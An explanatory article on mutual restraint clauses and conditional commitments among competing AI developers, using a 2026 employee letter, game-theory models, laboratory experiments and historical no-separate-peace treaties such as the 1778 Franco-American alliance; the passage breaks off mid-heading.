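# Mutual restraint clauses and conditional joint commitments among competing AI developers

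## What a mutual restraint clause is and why rivals would want one

A mutual restraint clause is a term in an agreement by which each party promises not to take a certain action on its own until the parties reach a stated goal or the others consent. Wartime allies use one, called a no-separate-peace clause, when they promise not to make peace without each other. AI companies would use one if they agreed that none of them would train a stronger model until all had passed certain safety tests. The idea gained attention in AI because many people inside the companies believe that no company can slow down by itself. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that employees of the leading developers published on July 28, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

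The signers were referring to the acceleration of AI research done by AI systems. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating this research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society may need the option to gain time, they argued, but the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. They therefore asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build those tools. Nolan pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that they did not ask any company to slow down now. Pacing means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, whereas a pause halts specified development work.

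The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. A copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. By August 2, Willison (2026) was quoting a count of 1,324.

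Their signatures do not bind any company. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, Meta declined to comment, and Google had not yet replied when Gold wrote *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The signers also disagree about what should follow. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, though he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government steps in.

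### The parts of a clause

Suppose two frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability) sign an agreement. Once either firm has a model that can do most of the work of its research staff, neither will train a stronger one until an outside laboratory has approved a set of safety tests or both firms agree to resume. If a third company overtakes them, either firm may resume training stronger models.

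The arrival of the research-capable model is the trigger, the event that brings the duty of restraint into force. The laboratory's approval and the firms' joint consent are release conditions, either of which ends the duty. The sentence about a third company is an escape clause, a term that lets a party relax its own duty, for example when a rival does not share it. Training the stronger model anyway would be defection, which means taking the separate action that the agreement forbids. The terms don't provide for verification, the means by which the parties or outsiders check that everyone is keeping the duty, so each firm would have to take the other's word.

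A conditional commitment is a promise to act in a certain way if, and only if, named others do so too. A single company can make one without any agreement, for example by announcing that it will pause if its three largest rivals pause. To be of much use, the announcement also has to specify what evidence would convince the company that its rivals have paused.

### Why each firm races

A table with two developers, A and B, shows the difficulty. The numbers are illustrative and stand for how good each outcome is for each firm overall.

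| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 6 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is A's best choice either way, and B's too, because the table is symmetrical. So both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each if both had restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Better information about B's plans does not help A, because racing gets A 2 more than restraint whatever B does.

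So a mutual restraint clause would raise each firm's payoff from 2 to 4, which gives both a reason to want one. But once one firm is keeping the clause, the other could raise its own payoff from 4 to 6 by breaking it.

Now suppose the lone racer's payoff falls from 6 to 3 and the other payoffs stay the same. The prize for getting ahead may be just as large, but the lone racer also faces danger from the system it built in a hurry, and that danger halves its payoff.

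| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B races, A should still race. But if B restrains, A now does better to restrain too, earning 4 rather than 3. Both restraining and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its own conduct alone. Game theorists usually call this a stag hunt or coordination game. A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to restrain. If A puts that chance at *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should restrain only when *p* is above two thirds. Two firms that both prefer mutual restraint can still end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will restrain.

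For this to work, the payoff from racing alone must be lower than the payoff from shared restraint, not equal to it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) lower the payoff from racing alone to 3, the same as for shared restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is technically right, but in their revised table a state that races does as well as a restrained one if its rival is restrained, and better (1 against 0) if its rival races. A cautious player would still race, because racing never leaves it worse off than restraint would.

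### Which table fits AI

Axios applied the first table, the prisoner's dilemma, to the companies behind the July letter in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Katzke and Futerman had already argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a "trust dilemma", the second table. Much of the disagreement is about how much the players fear a disaster that would strike all of them.

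*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a formula for the dividing line between a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can stand in for human thinking on most tasks. The first to arrive gets *A* and the other gets *B*, but if either accelerates, both lose *c*. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates still arrives first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain exceeds *c*, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, they face a coordination game. When *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter, the gain is 2, so a shared loss of 1 produces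 the game in the first table and a shared loss of 3 produces the game in the second.

The worse a catastrophe would be, the less likely it has to be for a developer to prefer shared restraint to building superintelligence alone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sets the value of nobody building it at zero. If winning is worth *W* and catastrophe is a loss of *D*, building alone breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is *W*/(*W* + *D*). Someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer shared restraint once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. At ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The harm from losing the race is not in the formula because a player suffers it only when the rival builds. One commenter objected that winning might be worth much more than the post allows, for example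 to a leader who expects superintelligence to save him from ageing and death, which would raise the threshold.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, assumes that a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. Its formulas give three cases for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest where the technology is fairly certain to work. If the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each will pause if the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Above that, a state would pause even if its rival raced. If one state is far ahead, another outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

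Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, thinks fear of catastrophe does not encourage restraint once a race is under way. If the rival deploys a system that fails, the player who waited is ruined too; if the system works, the player who waited gets almost nothing. The loss from catastrophe therefore counts equally against waiting and deploying, and cancels out. Tan attributes the difference from Abraham and colleagues to timing, since they model the choice before the race begins, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. In the tables above, Tan's case is the column where B races, and racing is A's best reply there in both versions. The main dispute is over whether A can do anything to keep B from racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it can, since a state that holds back makes its opponents substantially less likely to race.

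Rivals would not want a clause if both do better when neither restrains itself. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely, so on these payoffs alone they would turn down mutual restraint. Only the risk of disaster, which builds up over the whole game, changes this. Two safe players expect 59 each in total, while two unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so restraint becomes the better joint outcome once the chance of disaster exceeds about 13 percent.

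It is still unclear which table describes the AI companies. The models by Abraham and by Roussel concern states, and every threshold depends on estimates that informed people dispute. Two firms may also disagree about which table applies. If A fears disaster and believes the second table applies, while B does not and believes the first does, B will race whatever A does, and A's best reply is to race too. An arrangement that rests on trust alone therefore fails if even one rival is unworried.

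### Alone, in parallel or by contract

A company may promise to restrain itself whatever its rivals do. In the first table, the rival's best reply is to race, which leaves the company that made the promise with 0. In the second table, the same promise can lead both companies to restrain themselves if the rival believes it, because the rival then gets 4 from restraint and only 3 from racing.

Companies make matching promises when each publishes much the same commitment but owes the others nothing. Each can revise its own commitment at any time, and a company that breaks its word mainly risks its reputation. A contract is an exchange of promises that a court can enforce. It gives each party a claim against the others, so it can provide the penalty for defection that is needed in the situation shown in the first table.

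These forms can be hard to tell apart. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a "mutual auditor" with whom each developer would sign a separate agreement. Each would promise to pause certain work if its own model failed the auditor's tests, or if the auditor reported that another developer's model had failed. The developers would promise each other nothing, but one firm's failure would still stop work at the others, and a competition authority may see that as rivals agreeing to restrict output.

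### Seven questions to ask of any clause

1. Whom does it bind? A pact between two firms leaves a third free to overtake them, and a pact between companies may leave out the investors or governments that push them to go faster.

2. What does it forbid? "Racing" is too vague to breach. A ban on training runs above a stated amount of computing power gives the parties something to measure, though it may miss progress that comes from better methods.

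3. What ends the duty? It could be a date, a test result or the consent of the parties. The choice also hands out power. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a treaty that would end once countries had set up a joint global AI project; if a particular state had to take part, that state could keep the treaty in force by staying away.

4. How do the others see a breach? They have to see it in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which deals with countries, points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause that everyone honours, so a secret effort started later reaches the frozen frontier sooner. Inspections that are quick enough in the first year may be too slow in the fifth.

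5. What follows a breach? In the first table a firm gains 2 by defecting from shared restraint, so it must expect to lose more than 2 as a result. The loss may come from a court, from customers or from the rival's decision to race in later rounds.

6. How may a party leave? Exit with a year's notice gives the others time to prepare. A right to leave at once, for any reason, makes defection lawful and leaves very little of the duty.

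7. What do outsiders do? They may check compliance, punish a breach, forbid the agreement or profit from it by racing ahead. Experts told Nolan that the AI companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

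## How a conditional promise changes the game

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) explained how a company in a race can gain by giving up an option it would normally want to keep. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

In Schelling's example, a man would pay up to $20,000 for a house but hopes to get it for $16,000. If he just announces that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, in full view of the seller, that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale. However, the seller can undermine this commitment by offering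 the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

Schelling describes a promise as a commitment to the other party in a bargain. People need one whenever an agreement leaves someone with a reason to cheat. He gives the example of the "right" of corporations to be sued. No company wants to be sued, but a company that couldn't be sued would struggle to borrow money, because lenders would have no way to enforce repayment.

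In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section's first table, A could promise to restrain if B restrains and to race if B races. The promise to race needs no enforcement, because A would race in that case anyway. But A would gain 2 by racing when B restrains, so the promise to restrain needs a penalty larger than 2. If the penalty is 3, A gets 3 from cheating and 4 from keeping the promise. B can then expect 4 from restraint and 2 from racing, so it restrains.

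That works if B moves first. Schelling notes that if the firms choose at the same time, both must be able to make enforceable promises. In the second table, neither firm needs a penalty to keep its word.

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* also estimates how large the penalty needs to be. In its evolutionary model of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, some players pay to arrange an agreement before they play, and a partner who accepts and then cheats owes them compensation. The players who arrange agreements take over the population if the compensation roughly covers the cost of arranging the agreement plus the cost of cooperating, provided that the arrangement cost is not too high.

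Two companies that have promised each other restraint can release each other from the promise. If both come to prefer racing, neither will sue, even if the public wants the restraint to last. A promise meant to protect outsiders therefore needs someone other than the two companies who can enforce it.

### Two promises that refer to each other

Suppose both developers now promise, "I will restrain if you restrain." They keep their promises if both restrain, but also if both race, since neither promised to restrain against a racing rival. The promises alone therefore don't determine whether the developers both restrain or both race.

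Other pairs of promises have no consistent outcome. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two retailers who each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each price would have to be $50 below the other, which is impossible. The same problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma if one player commits to copy the other's move and the other commits to do the opposite of the first player's.

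To solve this problem, Kalai and colleagues propose making each promise depend on the other party's promise instead of on its action. A developer could sign a statement that reads, "I will restrain if you have signed this same statement, and otherwise I will race." Anyone who has read both firms' commitments can then work out what each must do. Each firm can sign the statement, restrain whatever happens, or race whatever happens. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

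| | B signs | B restrains regardless | B races regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 4, 4 | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **A restrains regardless** | 0, 6 | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A races regardless** | 2, 2 | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B signs, A gets 4 by signing, 0 by restraining regardless and 2 by racing regardless. In the other two columns, signing does as well as racing. So A never loses by signing, and it gains if B signs too. Joint restraint is now a stable outcome, which game theorists call an equilibrium, even though the firms play only once. But both firms racing, for 2 each, is also an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by signing if the other is going to race regardless.

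In the second table from the previous section, A had to be at least two-thirds sure that B would restrain before restraining was worthwhile. Signing a conditional promise removes that requirement. If B also signs, A gets 4. If B refuses and races, A races too and gets 2. A never gets the 0 that a firm receives for restraining alone.

The statement is harsher than necessary because a signer races even against a firm that has unconditionally committed to restraint. The firms could amend it to count such a firm as a signer, and both signing would still be an equilibrium.

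Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, had earlier obtained the same result with computer programs. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's text before choosing a move. The players can both submit the same program, which cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects if they differ. If one player submits something else, the other's program defects, so the deviator gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is 2 in the developers' game. The conditions are not circular because the programs compare texts before either acts. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the basic idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.

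Tennenholtz's second theorem covers games with any number of players and a finite number of moves. Each player's threat point is the highest payoff that player can guarantee when everyone else tries to keep it low. In the developers' game this is 2, because a firm can always race. Under the theorem, if the players can reach an outcome by choosing their moves independently, and that outcome gives each of them at least their threat point, then some set of programs makes it an equilibrium. The program lists the agreed moves and a punishment for each player. It compares the other players' texts with its own one by one, and if player 3's text is different, it carries out its share of the punishment for player 3. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

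The theorem does not determine the terms of the deal. Suppose that B always restrains and A races a quarter of the time. On average A gets 4.5 and B gets 3. Both are above 2, so a pair of identical programs can sustain this unequal deal as well as the equal one. If A visibly commits to the unequal program first, B must choose between 3 and 2, much as the seller of the house had to choose between $16,000 and no sale. Conditional promises solve the problem of cheating, but the firms still have to bargain over how much each restrains.

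For two players, Kalai and colleagues go further than Tennenholtz by letting them share a lottery. This matters when only one player can have the prize. In one example, players who choose independently and receive equal payoffs get at most 3⅛ each, while a fair draw gives them 5 each. The players can hold the draw without a referee. Each seals the number 1 or 2 in an envelope, and the contract awards the prize to one player if the numbers match and to the other if they don't. A player who picks at random has an even chance whatever the other does. In Kalai and colleagues' model, commitment is voluntary, and the method extends to more than two players.

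### What the theorems take for granted

Each side must be able to read the other's promise, and the promise must take effect automatically. Tennenholtz ensures this with a shared programming language that has no loops, so every program stops. In the retailers' case, Kalai and colleagues would have the newspaper reject any advertisement that did not produce a definite price. They describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life, and they leave open how much players can achieve with commitments that others can only partly observe.

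Companies don't fit these assumptions well. A developer can read its rival's published policy, but the rival's board can rewrite it the next day. The nearest everyday equivalent is a contract. Kalai and colleagues picture a real estate office with many contracts on the shelf, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. With so many to choose from, the two have to talk first to settle on one, though the talk itself doesn't bind them.

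The theorems also assume that each player knows what the others stand to gain. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* relaxes this assumption by letting a player promise to disclose private information if the other side does something in return. Two developers might want to make such promises if each is willing to disclose how close it is to a dangerous capability only when the other does the same.

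Tennenholtz's requirement of identical texts also means that two programs that behave the same way but differ by one character will defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call his equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that simulate their opponents instead of comparing texts. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, had earlier proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does what the opponent would do against it. Two such programs don't simulate each other forever, because eventually one of the simulated copies cooperates without running another simulation. Real companies would also need conditions that tolerate differences in wording, because their lawyers are unlikely to write identical policies.

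### When nothing binds the firms

Without a court or a self-executing program to enforce a promise, the only penalty for breaking it is the loss of future cooperation. Schelling observes that many agreements hold only because each party values later dealings more than what it could gain by cheating now.

Suppose the two developers face the first table every month. Each restrains as long as the other has done so, and races forever once it learns that the other has cheated. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff that arrives next month, as a share of the same payoff today. It is low if the firm is impatient, or if the contest may well end before next month. A firm that restrains forever gets

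4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ).

A firm that cheats gets 6 this month. Its rival sees the breach and races from then on, so the cheat gets 2 in every later month:

6 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 6 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that restraint is at least as good when 4 ≥ 6(1 − δ) + 2δ. The right-hand side equals 6 − 4δ, so the condition is δ ≥ 0.5. The firms can sustain restraint if next month's payoff is worth at least half as much to them as this month's.

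If the rival takes *k* months to notice, a developer that cheats gets 6 a month for *k* months and 2 a month after that. The condition becomes 4 ≥ 6(1 − δᵏ) + 2δᵏ, which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

| Months until the rival sees the breach | Lowest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |
| 24 | 0.97 |

The formula can also give a deadline for verification. Suppose the contest has a 10 percent chance of ending each month, after which no further payoffs arrive. Even a perfectly patient firm then has a δ of only 0.9. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, its rival has to discover cheating within six months.

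This assumes that the rival eventually sees the breach clearly. In a real market, it may see only a drop in its own business and have to guess whether somebody cheated, as members of the American railroad cartel did in the 1880s.

The argument for restraint also assumes that the rival can still retaliate when it discovers the cheating. Suppose a few months of secret training give the cheating firm a permanent lead, so that it gets 6 every month from then on. Cheating is then worth 6/(1 − δ) and restraint 4/(1 − δ), so cheating is the better choice whatever δ is. Greater patience does not help, because a more patient firm also places more value on a permanent lead.

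Whether restraint pays then depends on the chance *q* that the rival discovers the cheating in time to stop it. The cheat gets 2 a month if the rival does and 6 if it doesn't. Ignoring what the cheat earns while the cheating is hidden, restraint pays when 2*q* + 6(1 − *q*) ≤ 4, so *q* must be at least one half. If the permanent prize is 20 a month instead of 6, *q* must be at least 0.89. A firm that expects the second table's payoffs would not cheat even in secret, because the danger reduces a lone winner's payoff to only 3.

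Schelling suggests dividing a large bargain into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on the condition that the other does too, both may be afraid to go first. If they give in small instalments, each can stop as soon as the other does, so neither risks more than one instalment. Developers could pause for a month at a time and renew the pause only after checking that the others had paused too. But this protects them only if no single month is enough to win the race.

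A fixed end date also makes restraint harder to sustain. In the last month, the firms have no future cooperation to lose, so each will race. Both can foresee this, so they have no cooperation to protect in the month before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Repetition works better when the firms don't know which month will be the last, as when the duty ends with a test result.

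Some promises cover conduct that nobody can observe. Schelling suggests basing the bargain on something visible instead, even if it isn't what the parties care about most. Employers do this when they pay a salesman by his sales because they cannot measure his effort. If that fails, the parties can remove the means of cheating. Two countries that want to keep their forces off an island may have to make the island useless to both. Developers who took their spare chips out of service would be doing something similar.

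### From two firms to many

Most proposals for pacing AI involve more than two companies. In an example with five developers, each one that restrains itself loses 2.5 but makes the world safer, which is worth 1 to every developer, including itself. A developer that restrains itself alone gets 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so none will do it. If all five restrain themselves, each gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5.

The firms could use a threshold pledge, which economists also call an assurance contract. It takes effect only when enough firms have signed. If the threshold is all five firms, signing carries no risk, because the pledge lapses unless everyone else signs too. Once four have signed, the fifth gets 2.5 by joining and 0 by refusing. If the threshold is three, the pledge takes effect sooner, but three signers get only 0.5 each while the two outsiders get 3 each, so every firm would rather be an outsider.

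Even at a threshold of five, a firm that expects the pledge to fail has little reason to sign. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) addresses this problem by offering signers a bonus if too few people sign. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a public good costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. An entrepreneur offers to provide it if all ten pay $80. If too few agree, he returns their money and adds a bonus, say $5. Each person is then better off signing, whatever the others do. If the others refuse, a signer collects the $5. If they all sign, the last person gains $20 by signing and nothing by refusing, because the project would then fail.

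In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok reports that the bonuses worked in laboratory tests he ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. A LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, questions whether they can raise much money in practice, because the entrepreneur can seldom identify enough people who value the good above some minimum. For AI, a sponsor would have to promise to pay the developers that signed a pledge if it failed. The sponsor would also need to know what a pause is worth to each developer, which developers have good reasons to keep private.

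A threshold pledge also deters firms from leaving only if they believe the others would then abandon it. Suppose that all five developers have signed and one leaves. The remaining four get 1.5 each if they carry on and 0 if they give up, so they will want to waive the threshold. The first firm expects this and leaves because its payoff rises from 2.5 to 4. A second firm has the same incentive, since leaving raises its payoff from 1.5 to 3. Departures stop at three members. If one of them leaves, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they give up, and the leaver's payoff drops from 0.5 to 0.

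With a hundred participants and the same costs and benefits, the agreement still shrinks to three members. All hundred participants together then gain 292.5, about 3 percent of the 9,750 they would gain from full cooperation. A larger agreement can hold if the cost of restraint is higher. At a cost of 4.5, five developers would all stay in, because if one left, the other four could not gain by continuing. But each of the five gains only 0.5 from the agreement.

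The environmental economist Scott Barrett reached a similar conclusion with richer models of treaties that no outside authority enforces. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) presents two. The first determines the number of signatories, the terms and the conduct of non-signatories together. The second is a repeated game that rules out punishments the parties would later agree to cancel. In both models, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. This result is less discouraging for the small number of frontier AI developers than for nearly two hundred countries, but it would matter more if new companies kept reaching the frontier.

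Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. Trade restrictions might do both, but he warns that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. In the example, the penalty for leaving would have to exceed 1.5 to keep all five firms in the agreement, and somebody would have to be willing to impose it.

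The parties can also agree to match each other's efforts, so that restraint by one leads to more restraint by the rest. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* shows in theory that such agreements can increase both emission cuts and welfare compared with no agreement.

### What people do in the laboratory

*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) reports a 2018 experiment with 500 people in Munich on which kind of promise groups should negotiate. Participants played in groups of four, and each received money to keep or invest in a common project. An investment benefited the whole group but returned less to the investor than it cost, so a selfish player would invest nothing. In the main treatments, members differed in how much money they had and how much they gained from the project. Each person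 first decided whether to join the negotiations, then exchanged proposals for three minutes, and finally chose how much to invest. They played five rounds, with new groups each time.

Some groups negotiated individual commitments, where each participant settled only its own contribution. Others negotiated a tailored package that listed a contribution for every participant and took effect only if all accepted it. The remaining groups negotiated a uniform minimum, where each participant proposed a contribution and the lowest proposal applied to everyone. The uniform minimum builds a conditional promise into the rules. The participant with the lowest proposal can raise everyone's contribution by raising that proposal, and no participant has to contribute more than it proposed.

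The table gives average investment as a percentage of the level that was best for the group.

| What the group negotiated | Enforced | Not enforced | Enforced, identical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform minimum | 83 | 52 | 57 |
| Individual commitments | 45 | 34 | 41 |
| Tailored package | 48 | 34 | 58 |

With enforcement, the uniform minimum brought in nearly twice as much as the other two versions. Between 82 and 88 percent of people joined the negotiations in all three, so attendance does not explain the gap. The tailored packages failed mostly because participants agreed on one only 43 percent of the time. When the members were identical, an equal split was the obvious package, and the uniform minimum no longer outperformed it. AI developers differ in size, funding and technical position, so they are more like the unequal groups. A common safety test may therefore be easier for them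 to agree on than a separate limit for each.

Schmidt and Ockenfels found that groups with an unenforced uniform minimum invested 52 percent of the best level, although standard theory predicts no investment without enforcement. These groups invested more than those with enforced individual commitments, but a third less than the 78 percent they had promised. Participants earned about €20 each on average, and a company that could win a market by breaking its word would be much more tempted to do so. Schmidt and Ockenfels caution that changing the negotiating method may not increase cooperation outside the laboratory. They also note that a single reluctant member can reduce the uniform minimum to almost nothing. For climate policy, they suggest starting with a club of willing countries.

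Promises with explicit conditions have done well in other experiments. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) let each person offer to contribute if at least a chosen number of people contribute in total. They proved that if people stick to offers nobody can exploit, the group can settle only on efficient outcomes, where no one can gain without someone else losing. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* tested a later version, in which people named an amount they would give if total contributions reached a certain level. Almost 80 percent of outcomes were efficient when participants had complete information.

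*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews experiments in which players lose heavily if their joint contributions fall short of a threshold. Groups that knew the threshold usually contributed enough to stay safe. When it was uncertain, coordination collapsed and disaster was almost inevitable, although people still cooperated more than they did with no threshold at all. AI developers also face an uncertain threshold, since nobody can say at what level of capability a system would escape control.

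## Wartime treaties against a separate peace, 1778 to 1945

Wartime allies have often promised each other not to make peace alone, although no court could enforce the promise. An ally that leaves early saves lives and money, and the enemy may reward it with good terms. The allies that stay must then face the enemy's whole army. Fear of being left to fight alone can therefore be enough to make an ally leave before the others do.

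The table compares four such promises.

| Year | Who promised | What they promised not to do | What ended the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1778 | France and the United States | Conclude a truce or peace with Britain; lay down their arms | For a truce or peace, the partner's consent; for laying down arms, a treaty assuring American independence |
| 1914 | Britain, France and Russia; Japan and Italy joined in 1915 | Make a separate peace; demand peace terms without the allies' agreement | The end of the war or the allies' agreement |
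| 1940 | Britain and France | Negotiate or conclude an armistice or peace alone | The end of the war or the partner's agreement |
| 1942 | 26 governments, later 47 | Make a separate armistice or peace | Nothing stated |

None of the four texts sets a penalty for breaking the promise, provides a way to check that everyone is keeping it, or requires notice before leaving. An ally can hardly hide that it has stopped fighting, but it can negotiate with the enemy in secret, and by the time the others find out, it may be too late for them to change its mind.

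### France and the United States, 1778 to 1783

When France and the United States signed their alliance on 6 February 1778, the Americans had been fighting Britain for nearly three years and France was still at peace. Article 1 of the National Archives' *Treaty of Alliance with France* committed the two countries to fight together if France and Britain went to war while the American war continued. Article 2 made American independence the "essential and direct End" of the alliance, and Article 8 contained the two promises in the table.

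Those promises could end at different times. The duty to keep fighting ended once a treaty assured American independence, but the Americans still could not make peace until France consented. In the 1779 Treaty of Aranjuez, France promised Spain that it would fight on until Spain recovered Gibraltar. So even if Britain offered the Americans independence, they would still have to wait for the outcome of the siege of Gibraltar, which they had never promised to support.

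Congress then gave France even more control. The instructions in *Joint Commission to Negotiate a Peace Treaty*, which Huntington signed in June 1781, barred the American peace commissioners from undertaking anything without the "knowledge & concurrence" of the French ministers. They also required the commissioners to follow French advice, a provision Congress added after a conference with the French envoy. But these were orders from Congress to its own diplomats, so only Congress could punish them for disobedience. One of them, John Adams, may not have known about the order at first. It reached him in cipher, he decoded only a fragment of that paragraph, and he later wrote that he first saw the instruction when he arrived in Paris.

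Adams, Benjamin Franklin and John Jay did most of the negotiating with the British commissioner, Richard Oswald. On 29 November 1782, Franklin told the French foreign minister, the Count de Vergennes, that they had agreed on preliminary articles and hoped to send him a copy the next day. They signed on 30 November, before Vergennes had seen the terms.

The American commissioners had nevertheless made the agreement depend on France. *Preliminary Peace Treaty between the United States and Great Britain*, signed by Adams, Franklin and colleagues, recognises American independence and settles borders and fishing rights. But its opening sentence postpones the treaty itself until Britain and France have agreed on terms of peace. The editors of Adams's papers explain that the commissioners meant this sentence to satisfy Article 8 of the alliance. It made the articles a conditional commitment, with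 the terms already fixed but peace to begin only if France made peace too. A Dutch negotiator asked Adams whether the agreement was separate and whether it brought a truce. According to the diary published by the Massachusetts Historical Society, Adams answered "by no means" to both questions.

Robert Livingston, the American secretary for foreign affairs, noticed that the condition required only that Britain and France agree on terms, not that they sign a treaty. The American peace might therefore begin while France was still formally at war. He wanted Congress to declare that the peace would not take effect until the French had signed.

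#### Why the commissioners did not consult France

Jay gave their reasons in July 1783, in a draft reproduced in the *Editorial Note* in the Papers of John Adams. He wrote that Vergennes had opposed all four of the Americans' main demands. Vergennes thought it premature to insist that Britain recognise independence before negotiating, thought their border claims extravagant and their fishing claims too broad, and wanted them to restore the property of Americans who had sided with Britain. Jay thought it unwise to let a minister with those views help shape the treaty.

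Jay also drafted an explanation of why the commissioners had not shown Vergennes the finished articles before signing. The British prime minister, Lord Shelburne, had raised hopes of a quick peace and needed a result before Parliament met again, so he and Oswald had made concessions. The king had promised to ratify whatever Oswald signed and sealed, but not what Oswald agreed to in conversation. The Americans could therefore have lost their terms by delaying. Franklin thought the draft would offend the French and asked his colleagues to hold it back, so their letter to Livingston left out most of it.

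They also hid one article from France. Spain had taken West Florida from Britain during the war, and the article set the border farther north if Britain recovered the territory by the end of the war than if Spain kept it. The Americans were offering their enemy land that they would not offer Spain, France's ally. They argued that France had no interest in this land and that nothing in the alliance limited what they could do with it. Livingston objected that the article "shews a marked preference for an open Enemy". In *Robert R. Livingston to the American Peace Commissioners* (Livingston), he added that the article could hardly stay secret, because the British commander in New York had sent a copy to George Washington's headquarters without asking for secrecy.

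#### What the slight cost

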